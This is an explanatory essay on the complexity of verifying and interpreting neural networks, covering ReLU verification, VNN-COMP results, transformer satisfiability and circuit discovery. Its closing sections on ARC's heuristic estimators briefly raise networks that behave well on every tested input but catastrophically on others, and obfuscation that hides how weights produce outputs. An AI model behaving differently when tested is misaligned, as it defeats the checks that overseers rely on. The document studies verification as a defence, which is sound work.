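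Even a proof that a rule is hard to predict may not apply to the starting states that people care about. The proof for Rule 110 relies on carefully designed starting rows, so it doesn't establish that random rows are hard to predict. Wolfram calls the known ways of building universal computers from physical systems "arcane", but he argues that hard problems are common in physics. His evidence is partly that scientists study many systems only by simulation and know few shortcuts. That evidence covers only the shortcuts found so far, and scientists may find more.

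Irreducibility also doesn't rule out proofs about a system's entire future. A property that holds at every step can be easy to verify even when nobody knows a faster way to predict the run than simulating it. In Rule 110, for example, any seven neighboring cells determine the middle five at the next step, so checking all 128 combinations of seven cells is enough to prove that the rule never produces 01010. The parity analysis likewise proved that x stays even in every round of `search` without running any of them.

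## Apply the checks to verifying neural networks

Training a neural network sets its parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes. In a feed-forward network, the input passes once through a fixed series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the values it receives by parameters, adds the results and applies a simple function to the sum. No loop depends on the input, so every run takes the same number of steps.

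Rice's theorem doesn't apply to feed-forward networks, because they cannot contain arbitrary programs. Whether a network mislabels any image in a given set is decidable, since a computer stores each image in a fixed number of bits and there are only finitely many to try. But there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of just 32 × 32 pixels, so a verifier needs a better method than trying them all.

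### Up to 2ⁿ linear cases

Most research on verifying networks concerns the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs its sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. A ReLU is on in the first case and off in the second. Once we know which units are on, the network's output is a linear function of its input, which is easy to analyse. Here is a network with two inputs and three ReLUs:

f(x, y) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(x + y)

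Suppose x and y lie between −1 and 1, and we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Three units can be on or off in eight combinations, but two of these are impossible, because two positive numbers cannot have a negative sum and two negative numbers cannot have a positive one. The other six are:

| ReLU(x) | ReLU(y) | ReLU(x + y) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | On | x + y − (x + y) = 0 |
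| On | Off | On | x − (x + y) = −y |
| On | Off | Off | x |
| Off | On | On | y − (x + y) = −x |
| Off | On | Off | y |
| Off | Off | Off | 0 |

The output is at most 1 in every row, which proves the property for all of the infinitely many real inputs.

A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ cases, and it reaches that maximum if each of n inputs feeds its own ReLU. Linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, can check each case in polynomial time, so checking every case always gives an answer, but there may be far too many to check. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLUs, and so up to 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

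### How to hide a formula in a network

Guy Katz and four colleagues proved in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property. If such an input exists, a list of the units it turns on serves as a witness, because linear programming can quickly find a violating input from that list. Deciding whether no input violates the property is the complementary problem, so it is in coNP.

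One can show that the problem is NP-hard by turning a satisfiability problem into a network. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark called SAT ReLU that does this with a single hidden layer of units between the input and the output. Each true/false variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For a condition such as "a or b or not c", one unit can compute ReLU(c − a − b), which is 1 if the condition fails (a and b are 0 and c is 1) and 0 otherwise. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of all such units, so it reaches 1 only if every condition holds.

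This isn't quite enough, because a network's inputs can also be fractions. No true/false setting satisfies all four of these conditions:

- a or b
- a or not b
- not a or b
- not a or not b

But if a and b are both ½, the unit for each condition outputs 0, as if the condition held. A second output therefore adds up x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all inputs x. This expression is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The verifier must decide whether any set of input values makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. Such a set exists if and only if the formula is satisfiable.

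The benchmark's largest formulas have 100 variables and up to 500 conditions, and need only 700 hidden units. A verifier that was fast on every network of this kind would also be a fast satisfiability solver.

In 2021, Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired some gaps in the original NP-completeness proof and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer, so shallow networks are not easy to verify in general. But the proof relies on networks that encode satisfiability formulas, which nobody trains a network to do, so it does not show how hard it is to verify the networks that people use.

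### Results from the verification competition

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, provides the best evidence. Its organisers give each tool a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. The 2026 competition had 3,618 of these tasks, covering 553 networks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

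α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. In the 2025 main track, it proved 1,493 properties, found 1,082 counterexamples and gave no wrong answers. The best tool on each benchmark gets the full 100 points however many tasks it leaves unsolved, so α,β-CROWN's score of 1,567 out of a possible 1,600 doesn't mean it solved 98% of the tasks. Second place in 2026 went to Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University made in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

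The leading tools combine a form of abstract interpretation with splitting into cases. In the example above, an interval analysis bounds ReLU(x) and ReLU(y) within [0, 1] and ReLU(x + y) within [0, 2]. The resulting output range, [−2, 2], is too imprecise to prove that the output never exceeds 1. A verifier can split the problem by whether x and y are positive. If both are positive, all three units are on, and a tool that keeps linear expressions instead of intervals gives an output of exactly 0. If both are negative, the output is also 0. If only one is positive, the output is at most that input, since the third unit can only reduce it. These four cases prove the property without splitting on the third unit.

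Splitting is necessary only for unstable units, which can be on or off within the range of inputs being checked. If x lies in [0.5, 1] and y in [0, 1], every unit in the example is on throughout, so there is only one case to check. Smaller input ranges tend to leave fewer units unstable, so a network with millions of units may have far fewer than 2ⁿ cases.

The same function can also be easier or harder to verify depending on how the network computes it. A tool called ReluSplitter makes verification harder by rewriting a network to compute the same function with more unstable units. Developers can instead train networks to be easier to verify, as the team behind the verifier CORA did for some of the networks in one competition set. Like programmers who use Rust, developers who do this accept limits on what they build to make it easier to check.

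The tools prove many kinds of property:

| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Control tasks (Cersyve) | 1,000–4,000 | The system stays safe from every state within set bounds |
| Sentence classifier (safeNLP) | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's rewordings gets the same label |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | The advice follows ten rules over ranges of aircraft positions and speeds |
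| Small image transformers (ViT) | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if each colour value changes by at most 1/255 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | The label stays the same under small changes to the image |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | The label stays the same when between one and all 150,528 input values change |

The properties checked for larger networks are mostly local, meaning they concern small changes to a particular image. A proof about one image does not cover the next photograph the network receives. The control benchmark covers every state within its bounds, but its networks have only a few thousand parameters and two to six inputs.

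As with tools for ordinary programs, each tool has a tradeoff. The top tools are sound but often run out of time. SobolBox is unsound because it can report that a property holds after only testing inputs, and it gave 55 wrong answers in the main track in 2025. Another tool, NNV, can handle larger networks with a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

Many verifiers also assume exact real numbers, whereas computers round. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. When they rescored the results and accepted violations that were off by up to a millionth, SobolBox's count of wrong answers rose from 55 to 437. For 2026 they required a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly. A counterexample whose output misses the required range by at most 0.0001 still earns points, but it no longer counts as proof that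 another tool was wrong. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may therefore not hold for the network as it runs on a particular machine, just as a proof about unlimited whole numbers may not hold for 32-bit integers.

### Transformers and inputs of any length

Language models are transformers, which read a sequence of tokens that can in principle be any length. In an attention layer, each position computes a score for the other positions and takes a weighted average of their contents. Most models compute the weights with softmax, which gives every position some weight and gives more to positions with higher scores. Theorists often use hardmax instead, which divides the weight equally among the positions with the highest score and gives none to the rest.

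Every run on a finite input still ends, but there are now infinitely many possible inputs. That can be enough to make a question undecidable, as it was for the function `watch`, whose loops are all bounded.

In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied encoders, which are transformers that read an input and return an answer rather than generating text. Their satisfiability problem is to decide whether a given encoder accepts any input at all. Many verification questions have this form. For example, to verify that an encoder accepts only messages in which a value follows every key, we can ask whether it accepts any message that breaks this rule.

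The problem is semi-decidable, because we can try every input in order of length until the encoder accepts one. Sälzer and colleagues proved five theorems about when it is decidable and how hard it is:

| Arithmetic | Length of input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Any the encoder can compute with | At most n, written in unary | NP-complete |
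| Any the encoder can compute with | At most n, written in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Fixed number of bits, with repeating position codes | Unlimited | In NEXPTIME |
| Fixed number of bits, with any position codes | Unlimited | Decidable and NEXPTIME-hard |

The two rows with a length limit are parts of one theorem. Their upper bounds hold for every encoder that runs in polynomial time, and their hardness results hold for any class of encoders that includes the ones in the first row.

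### Checking a tiling in four layers

The undecidability proof uses tilings whose rows record the steps of a Turing machine, as Berger's did. The rows here form a triangle, each one tile longer than the last. This leaves enough room because a Turing machine can reach at most one new square of its tape at each step. The encoder's input lists the rows one after another:

```
row 0    A
row 1    B C
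row 2    D E F

input:   A B C D E F
```

The encoder must accept an input only if the input lists a complete triangle with the right first and last tiles, and every tile matches its neighbours. The first two layers compute each tile's row and column from its place in the sequence. In the third layer, attention retrieves the previous tile, the next tile and the tile directly below. The tile below a tile in row i comes i + 1 places later in the sequence, so C, in row 1, has to match E, two places later. The fourth layer combines the results of these checks. A suitable tiling exists if and only if the Turing machine halts, so the satisfiability problem is undecidable.

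Four layers are enough for this, so the problem is undecidable even for shallow transformers. Undecidability depends on numbers that can distinguish all positions in the input, however long it is. The numbers in the proof grow only polynomially with the input's length, so the number of bits they need grows logarithmically. The problem therefore remains undecidable in the second row of the table.

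If the input's length is limited, an accepted input serves as a witness, and running the encoder confirms it. The problem is therefore in NP if the limit is written in unary. If the limit is written in binary, the witness can be exponentially longer than the written limit, so the problem is in NEXPTIME.

An encoder whose arithmetic uses a fixed number of bits can distinguish only limited kinds of input. Sälzer and colleagues show that if the position codes also repeat, one can cut pieces out of a very long accepted input without changing the answer. Any encoder that accepts some input therefore accepts one of at most exponential length, which puts the problem in NEXPTIME.

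Sälzer and colleagues could not prove a matching lower bound for repeating position codes. In the tiling proof, the encoder has to reject inputs that are too long, so its position codes must not repeat too soon. But the length of the repeating pattern counts as part of the encoder's size, so a long enough pattern would make the encoder exponentially larger. They therefore allowed arbitrary position codes when proving NEXPTIME-hardness.

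The undecidability in these theorems depends on precision that can grow without limit, but real transformers use a fixed number of bits. With fixed precision, the problem is decidable but can still be intractable. Sälzer and colleagues point out that their hardness proofs need hardmax and might not hold for softmax. Some later work covers softmax, but it also assumes unlimited precision. The theorems apply only to methods that are both sound and complete. They did not rule out the transformer verification methods that existed when Sälzer and colleagues wrote, because those methods were incomplete.

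### When attention finds the most recent match

*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves a higher lower bound for fixed-precision transformers. In its model, each position attends to exactly one other position, and the transformer can restrict attention to earlier positions and break ties in favour of the nearest. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one input is EXPSPACE-complete, as is deciding whether two of them accept the same inputs.

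These transformers need no position codes, because the input can contain its own numbering. Suppose each tile comes with its column number in binary. To check a tile against the one above it, the transformer attends to the most recent earlier tile with the same number. With n binary digits, each row can have 2ⁿ tiles, enough to record one step of a machine with 2ⁿ squares of tape. Such a machine can count up to about 2 to the power 2ⁿ before it stops. The shortest input accepted by a transformer of size polynomial in n can therefore be longer than that. For n = 10, this is more than 10³⁰⁸ tokens.

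For the upper bound, Bergsträßer and colleagues translate the transformer into an LTL formula, which may be exponentially longer. Deciding whether any input satisfies an LTL formula takes memory polynomial in the formula's length, so the procedure takes memory exponential in the transformer's size. If attention is restricted to earlier positions and breaks ties in favour of the earliest one, the problem drops to NEXPTIME. The complexity class therefore depends on details of attention that might seem unimportant.

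It is unclear whether this lower bound applies to ordinary language models. Bergsträßer and colleagues do not settle how compactly softmax transformers with fixed precision can represent the same problems, and their proof needs inputs far longer than any real model can read. A model's context window, the longest sequence it can process at once, usually has far fewer tokens than the model has parameters. Deciding whether some prompt within the window produces a given next token is therefore in NP, because the prompt itself is a witness. Searching every prompt is still infeasible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of just 100 tokens.

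### Models that generate text or use tools

A language model generates text by choosing a token, adding it to the input and running again. The network is the body of a loop, and the text it has written so far works as memory. Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved in 2021 that a transformer of this kind with exact arithmetic is Turing-complete. Each new token can record one step of a Turing machine, including what the machine writes and which way its head moves. Attention finds the symbol under the head by retrieving the most recent step that wrote to that square. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) cites a later paper by Hongjian Jiang and colleagues that extends Turing-completeness to softmax transformers.

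Whether a model ever stops writing is therefore undecidable for idealised models that can write forever. A real model has to either stop when its context window is full or drop its oldest tokens. If it stops, we can find out what it does on a given prompt by running it. If it drops tokens, always chooses the most probable next token and has no other memory, it must eventually stop or enter a loop. But a window of a million tokens, with a vocabulary of 100,000, has 10⁵,⁰⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰ possible contents, so this could take far longer than anyone can wait.

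Most models choose tokens at random, according to probabilities the network computes. In exact arithmetic, softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so the model can write any sentence. A useful property to verify therefore has to limit how probable a sentence is, unless the software around the model removes unlikely tokens.

Tools and external memory change the first check more than text generation does. Even a model with fixed-width arithmetic and a short context window can serve as a Turing machine's table of rules, with files as its tape. Dale Schuurmans showed in 2023 that Flan-U-PaLM, an existing Google language model, could carry out the rules of a small universal Turing machine when a simple program managed its memory. If a model can run Python code, the combined system is Turing-complete even if the model only passes its input to Python.

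Rice's theorem then applies to questions about what such systems do in general, if we treat their memory as unlimited. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, reports that Agarwal made the same distinction in 2026, classifying the problem of deciding whether a system meets a nontrivial behavioural requirement on all its inputs as NP-hard for feed-forward networks and undecidable for Turing-complete architectures. With a fixed amount of disk space, the question is decidable again, but the system's possible states now include everything that could be on the disk.

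The network at the centre of such a system still does a fixed amount of arithmetic each time it chooses a token. We can therefore ask decidable questions about a single step, such as whether any input within the window makes the model call a particular tool. Answering them for every step does not answer every question about a long run, because what the model writes or stores at one step becomes part of its later input.

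### How far verifiers are from language models

The α,β-CROWN team made the transformers in VNN-COMP small enough for verifiers to have a chance of verifying them. The two image transformers have two or three layers and correctly label only about 60% of ordinary test images. The larger one has 76,000 parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion, which is over 7,000 times as many as VGG-16, the largest network in the competition, and 13 million times as many as the larger image transformer.

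The number of parameters is only a rough guide to difficulty. One competition benchmark has networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and some of the VGG-16 tasks change a single pixel. The number of unstable units matters more. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, while GPT-3 computes about 4.7 million for every token it reads, in its feed-forward layers alone. GPT-3's units use a smooth function similar to ReLU, so they don't divide neatly into on and off, and a verifier also has to bound their curves. A property that covered every possible wording of a prompt would allow every token to change, which would probably leave a large share of the units unstable.

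The safeNLP benchmark comes closest to verifying a property of language. Its designers take sentences, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and generate rewordings of each. A language model turns each rewording into a list of numbers, and the designers draw the smallest box that contains all the lists for one sentence. The verifier checks whether a small network gives every point in the box the same label. These tasks make up almost a third of the 2026 competition, but the network has only 128 hidden units. The proof doesn't cover the much larger language model that produces the network's input, or any new rewording that falls outside the box.

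Bergsträßer and colleagues describe transformers as "largely out of reach" of practical verification, unlike feed-forward networks. The tools struggle because the bounds they compute loosen with each layer, and attention loosens them further by multiplying uncertain values together. Splitting into more cases can restore the lost precision, but the number of cases may grow exponentially. Neither undecidability nor the EXPSPACE bound explains the gap between transformers and feed-forward networks, since the competition's transformers are finite and take images of a fixed size as input.

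## Apply the checks to interpreting neural networks

The computational difficulty of understanding a network is undefined until someone specifies what counts as an explanation. Researchers have mostly studied two kinds of explanation. One is a list of the input features behind a particular decision, and the other is a neural circuit, a subset of the network's units that accounts for some behaviour. Checking a proposed explanation of either kind is much like verification, and finding one also requires a search.

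### Explaining a single decision

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a linear model. An applicant gets 4 points for a steady income, 3 for savings, 2 for a permanent job and 1 for a clean credit history, and the bank lends to anyone with at least 5 points. Someone with all four features gets 10 points and a loan. There are several ways to ask why:

- Does a given set of features guarantee the loan, whatever the others are? Income and savings do, because they are worth 7 points. Such a set is a sufficient reason.
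- What is the smallest sufficient reason? It has two features, because no single feature is worth 5 points.
- How few features would have to change to reverse the decision? Two again. Without income the applicant still has 6 points, but without income and savings only 3.
- If we know only some features, how many combinations of the others lead to a loan? For someone with savings, six of the eight combinations do.

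*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses queries about input features to compare simpler models with multilayer perceptrons, which are feed-forward networks with fully connected layers. The table gives the complexity of the four queries when every feature is yes or no. #P is the class of problems that require counting witnesses rather than deciding whether one exists.

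| Query | Decision tree | Linear model | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these features guarantee the decision? | In P | In P | coNP-complete |
| Do some k features guarantee it? | NP-complete | In P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Would changing at most k features reverse it? | In P | In P | NP-complete |
| How many combinations give this decision? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

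The smallest sufficient reason is easy to find for a linear model, by taking the features with the most points first, but harder to find for a decision tree. For every path in the tree that leads to the opposite answer, a sufficient reason must include at least one feature where the applicant's value doesn't match the path. Choosing the fewest features that do this is an example of the hitting set problem, which is NP-complete.

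For a perceptron, even checking a sufficient reason is a verification problem, because it means showing that no setting of the other features changes the decision. Finding a small sufficient reason means asking whether there is a small set of features such that, for every setting of the others, the decision stays the same. This is like the game with six switches, but with only one turn for each player. Problems of this form make up the class Σ₂ᵖ, which contains NP and coNP and lies inside PSPACE.

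Neither trees nor linear models are consistently harder, since each is easier than the other on one query. Perceptrons are at least as hard as both on all four queries. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that finding a small sufficient reason is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer.

### Four kinds of circuit in a toy network

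A sufficient reason identifies which inputs matter but not how the network uses them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, therefore look for circuits. A circuit is sufficient if the network still gives the same output when all units outside the circuit are turned off. The whole network is trivially sufficient, so the useful circuits are small.

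Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a toy network that shows how many meanings "small" can have. With simpler names, its inputs are two bits, x and y. It has six units, and it outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1:

| Unit | Value |
|---|---|
| v1 | y |
| v2 and v3 | x |
| v4 and v5 | 1 if x and y differ, otherwise 0 |
| v6 | Always 0 |

The units v2 and v3 cancel out, and so do v4 and v5, so the output is always y. Sixteen of the 64 possible subsets of units are sufficient on all four inputs. They include examples of each kind of circuit:

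- A minimum circuit has the fewest units of any sufficient circuit. Here it is {v1}.
- A minimal circuit contains no smaller sufficient circuit. {v2, v4} is minimal but not minimum. Neither of its units gives y alone, but together they do.
- A quasi-minimal circuit is sufficient and has at least one known breaking point, a unit whose removal makes it fail. {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} is quasi-minimal, with v1 as a breaking point, although four of its units are unnecessary.

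Whether a circuit matches the network can also depend on which inputs we test. A circuit is locally faithful if it matches the network on a given set of inputs, and globally faithful if it matches on every possible input. The circuit {v4} matches the toy network when x is 0 but not when x is 1. Someone who tested it only with x = 0 would wrongly conclude that v4 alone computes the answer. Interpretability researchers have found similar cases in real networks, where a circuit works on the test data but fails on other inputs.

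### Which circuit questions are hard

Adolfi and colleagues worked out the complexity of many questions about circuits in multilayer perceptrons. These are some of them:

| Question | On given inputs | On all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most k units? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does removing some k or fewer units change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
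| Do some k or fewer units overlap every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| How many sufficient circuits have at most k units? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Which units respond to one set of inputs and not another? | In P | Open |
| What is one quasi-minimal circuit? | In P | Open |

In the first row, a small circuit is its own witness on given inputs, because running it confirms the answer. Confirming it on all inputs is a verification problem, which raises the question to Σ₂ᵖ. We can translate the question about given inputs into a satisfiability formula of reasonable length and give it to a solver, but theorists doubt that a similar translation exists for the question about all inputs.

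The first question is hard even for shallow networks. Under standard assumptions, it is not fixed-parameter tractable even when the parameter combines the network's depth, its numbers of inputs and outputs, its largest weight and the size of the circuit. A network of 1,000 units contains 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten units, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 8 million years. The theorem suggests that no method can always avoid this kind of growth.

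Adolfi and colleagues also show limits on approximation. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time method can always find a circuit within a fixed number of units of the minimum size, and some percentage margins are too small for any such method to always meet. These results do not rule out a polynomial-time method that always finds a circuit at most, say, twice the minimum size.

They also exclude fast methods that fail on only a polynomial number of networks, relative to the size of the input. This doesn't rule out fast methods that work on typical networks. The number of possible networks grows exponentially, so a method could fail on far more than a polynomial number and still succeed on almost all of them.

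### A fast search that settles for less

Quasi-minimal circuits are easier to find because one breaking point is enough. Adolfi and colleagues gave a fast algorithm for this, which Hadad and colleagues describe as a binary search. The algorithm puts the units in some order, and each circuit it tests consists of the first k units for some k. The whole network is sufficient, so if the empty circuit is not, there must be some k for which the first k units are sufficient but the first k − 1 are not. Unit k is then a breaking point. The search keeps one sufficient circuit and a smaller insufficient one, and repeatedly tests a circuit halfway between them.

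Here is the search on the toy network, first with the units in order from v1 to v6 and then in reverse. Each test covers all four inputs.

| Order | Units tested | Output | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | v1, v2, v3 | y | Yes |
| Forward | v1 | y | Yes |
| Reverse | v6, v5, v4 | 0 | No |
| Reverse | v6, v5, v4, v3 | x | No |
| Reverse | v6, v5, v4, v3, v2 | 0 | No |

In the forward order, the search stops with {v1}, the smallest sufficient circuit. In reverse order, it stops with the whole network, because the six units together are sufficient but the other five are not sufficient without v1. Both answers are quasi-minimal, so the guarantee allows a circuit six times as large as necessary.

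A network with a million units needs only about 20 tests. Each test takes a few runs of the network if it covers only given inputs, but covering all inputs makes it a verification problem, and nobody knows whether a polynomial-time method exists for that.

In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced a widely used heuristic that removes one component at a time if doing so has little effect on the network's behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues argue that the heuristic is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, but that a method this fast is unlikely to find minimal circuits below a given size. This would explain why the circuits it finds often contain superfluous units, fail on new inputs and vary with the settings. The complexity of finding a minimal circuit with no limit on its size is still open.

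### The reply that trained networks are not worst cases

As in verification, the hardness proofs use specially built networks, and trained networks might be easier to explain. This objection is serious because satisfiability solvers succeed on industrial formulas despite the problem's worst-case hardness.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a helpful structure but think the evidence so far is against it. They cite experiments in which different heuristics found different circuits for the same behaviour, and in which many circuits were not faithful. These failures show that the heuristics are unreliable on trained networks, but not that every fast method would fail. The disagreements may also arise partly because a network has several correct circuits.

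The results also depend on what counts as a unit. Adolfi and colleagues studied multilayer perceptrons with each neuron as a unit. Transformers contain perceptrons, so the results are relevant to neuron-level searches in language models. But an analyst who treats whole layers as units might have only 12 units and 4,096 possible circuits. Searching those takes little compute, although someone would still have to explain what happens inside each layer.

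### Circuits with proofs

Hadad and colleagues tested how hard it is to find circuits with guarantees in real trained networks. They required a circuit's output to stay within a set tolerance of the network's for every image in a continuous region around each sample, not only for the sampled images. To check this, they placed a copy of the circuit beside the full network, fed both the same input, and used α,β-CROWN, the winning verifier from the competition, to prove that the outputs could not differ by more than the tolerance. They searched for circuits by going through the units one by one and removing each unit if the smaller circuit still passed.

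The experiments used small image networks of the kind used in the verification competition. For handwritten digits (MNIST), each unit was a neuron. For everyday objects (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet), each unit was a filter, a group of neurons that detects the same pattern across an image. The table compares the certified search with the same search using samples.

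| Images | Time with samples | Time with proofs | Units with samples | Units with proofs | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.23 seconds | 50 minutes | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% |
| MNIST | 0.31 seconds | 10 minutes | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% |
| GTSRB | 0.11 seconds | 17 minutes | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% |
| TaxiNet | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% |

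All the certified circuits necessarily held, because the search rejects any circuit that fails. The guarantee added only about one to three units on average, but it made the search roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times slower.

Researchers commonly set the units outside the circuit to zero or to their average value, but this choice is arbitrary. In a second experiment, Hadad and colleagues instead required the circuit to work for any values these units could take on inputs in the region. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits that ordinary methods found met this requirement. Certified searches took up to 90 minutes, and on MNIST they found slightly smaller circuits than the ordinary methods did.

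Removing units one at a time does not always lead to a minimal circuit, because adding a unit can break a working circuit. In the toy network, {v1, v2, v3} fails if we remove any single unit but works if we remove v2 and v3 together, and adding v2 to {v1} breaks it. Hadad and colleagues proved that adding units cannot break a working circuit if the circuit has to satisfy both of their requirements, over suitable regions, and if every mixture of unit values from different inputs counts as possible. A single pass through the units then always ends with a minimal circuit.

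Under the same conditions, Hadad and colleagues could also look for minimum circuits. A blocking set is a group of units whose removal makes every circuit fail, so a working circuit must include at least one unit from every blocking set. The smallest circuit is the smallest set that does this, so finding it is the hitting set problem again. They searched for blocking sets of up to three units and used a solver to find the fewest units that include at least one from each of these sets. This number is a lower bound on the size of any working circuit. In some runs, the circuit from the single pass had exactly that many units, so it was a minimum circuit.

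So the worst-case theorems did not prevent an exact answer for some trained networks. But these networks are tiny compared with language models, and the method needs a verification proof at every step, so it works only on networks that verifiers can handle.

### An undecidable definition of understanding

A more demanding definition of understanding can lead to undecidability. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard techniques of neuroscience to a simulated MOS 6502, an early microprocessor, while it ran games such as Donkey Kong. They had access to every detail of the chip, but the techniques did not reveal how it worked. Gurushankar and Grover (2021) responded in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* by defining understanding as the ability to change a system in a controlled way.

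In this definition, an analyst receives a complete description of a network and must write a short program. Given a class of desired behaviours, the program must output the smallest set of interventions that would make the network behave in one of those ways. An intervention changes what one node computes at one time step. The length limit is meant to exclude brute force, such as storing the result of every possible intervention.

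Gurushankar and Grover proved that no algorithm can produce such a program for every network. If one could, we could use the program to find the smallest set of interventions that makes a network return, say, the square of its input. This set would be empty exactly when the network already squares its input. The algorithm would therefore let us decide whether any given network has this semantic property, which Rice's theorem rules out if the networks are Turing-complete.

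The first check shows that the undecidability result assumes recurrent networks, which can run for any number of steps, and nodes that can each store infinitely many values, such as fractions of any length. Gurushankar and Grover prove that if nodes can store only finitely many values, as in any real computer, each network is equivalent to a finite automaton. The problem is then decidable, though it may still be intractable.

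The proof also has little to do with understanding. It relies only on the case in which no intervention is necessary, and it works even with no limit on the program's length. The definition is undecidable because it includes an undecidable verification problem.

Finding where to intervene can be much easier in a familiar network. Gurushankar and Grover consider one that computes the fast Fourier transform, a standard method in signal processing. If a single intervention can change a certain group of 2ᵏ outputs in the desired way, it can be made at a node k steps back from any of them. An analyst who knows the network's design can find that node without searching.

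### Heuristic arguments instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit AI safety organisation, wants explanations that an algorithm can use to estimate how often a network will do something catastrophic. These explanations need not provide certainty or be readable by humans. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) defined the heuristic estimators that would produce such estimates. An estimator might, for example, treat two events as independent until it receives information that connects them.

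The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example of the benefit. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if it meets three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ samples to estimate this, but someone who knows the structure can measure each condition separately, using about three million samples in total.

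The approach works only if there is structure to find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that if an outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a conjecture about reversible Boolean circuits, in which no two inputs give the same output.

For a reversible Boolean circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, the coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ such inputs, and if the outputs were random, each would end in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The chance that none of them does is about e to the power −2ⁿ, which is less than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴ for n = 10.

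A circuit that flips every bit has this property because it turns the final zeros into ones, so its structure explains the coincidence. According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time checker that accepts some short explanation for every circuit with the property but accepts no explanation for 99% of random circuits.

The 99% matters because if the checker had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most theorists doubt. A heuristic argument may still be misleading. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the rest. Its chance of having the property is then about 37%, so having it would no longer be an outrageous coincidence. The checker has to accept this structure as an explanation, even though most circuits with it lack the property.

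Nobody has proved the conjecture, and ARC suspects that the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle it if it is true. ARC says it might change direction if the conjecture were refuted. Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that short explanations exist, not that anyone can find them.

Finding an explanation of a finished network may be infeasible, because obfuscation could hide how its weights produce its outputs. ARC therefore wants to build the explanation during training, as the network acquires its structure. *Competing with sampling* conjectures that this would take at most about as long as the training.

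### Estimating a network's average without running it

Calculating a network's exact average output is #P-hard in general, because a network can encode a formula so that the number of settings satisfying the formula can be computed from the average. ARC's more modest goal, the matching sampling principle, is that every kind of network should have an estimator that uses an explanation to do at least as well as random sampling in the same amount of time.

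The estimator must be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it may not extrapolate from the outputs it has examined to the rest. Suppose it is given only an argument that the average output should be 0, and then the outputs for 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, all of which are 1. It should estimate the average as 100/2ⁿ, whereas a sampling method would estimate 1. It may move to 1 only if someone supplies a structural reason for the other outputs to be 1 as well. The rule is meant to protect against a network that behaves well on every input its testers try but badly on others.

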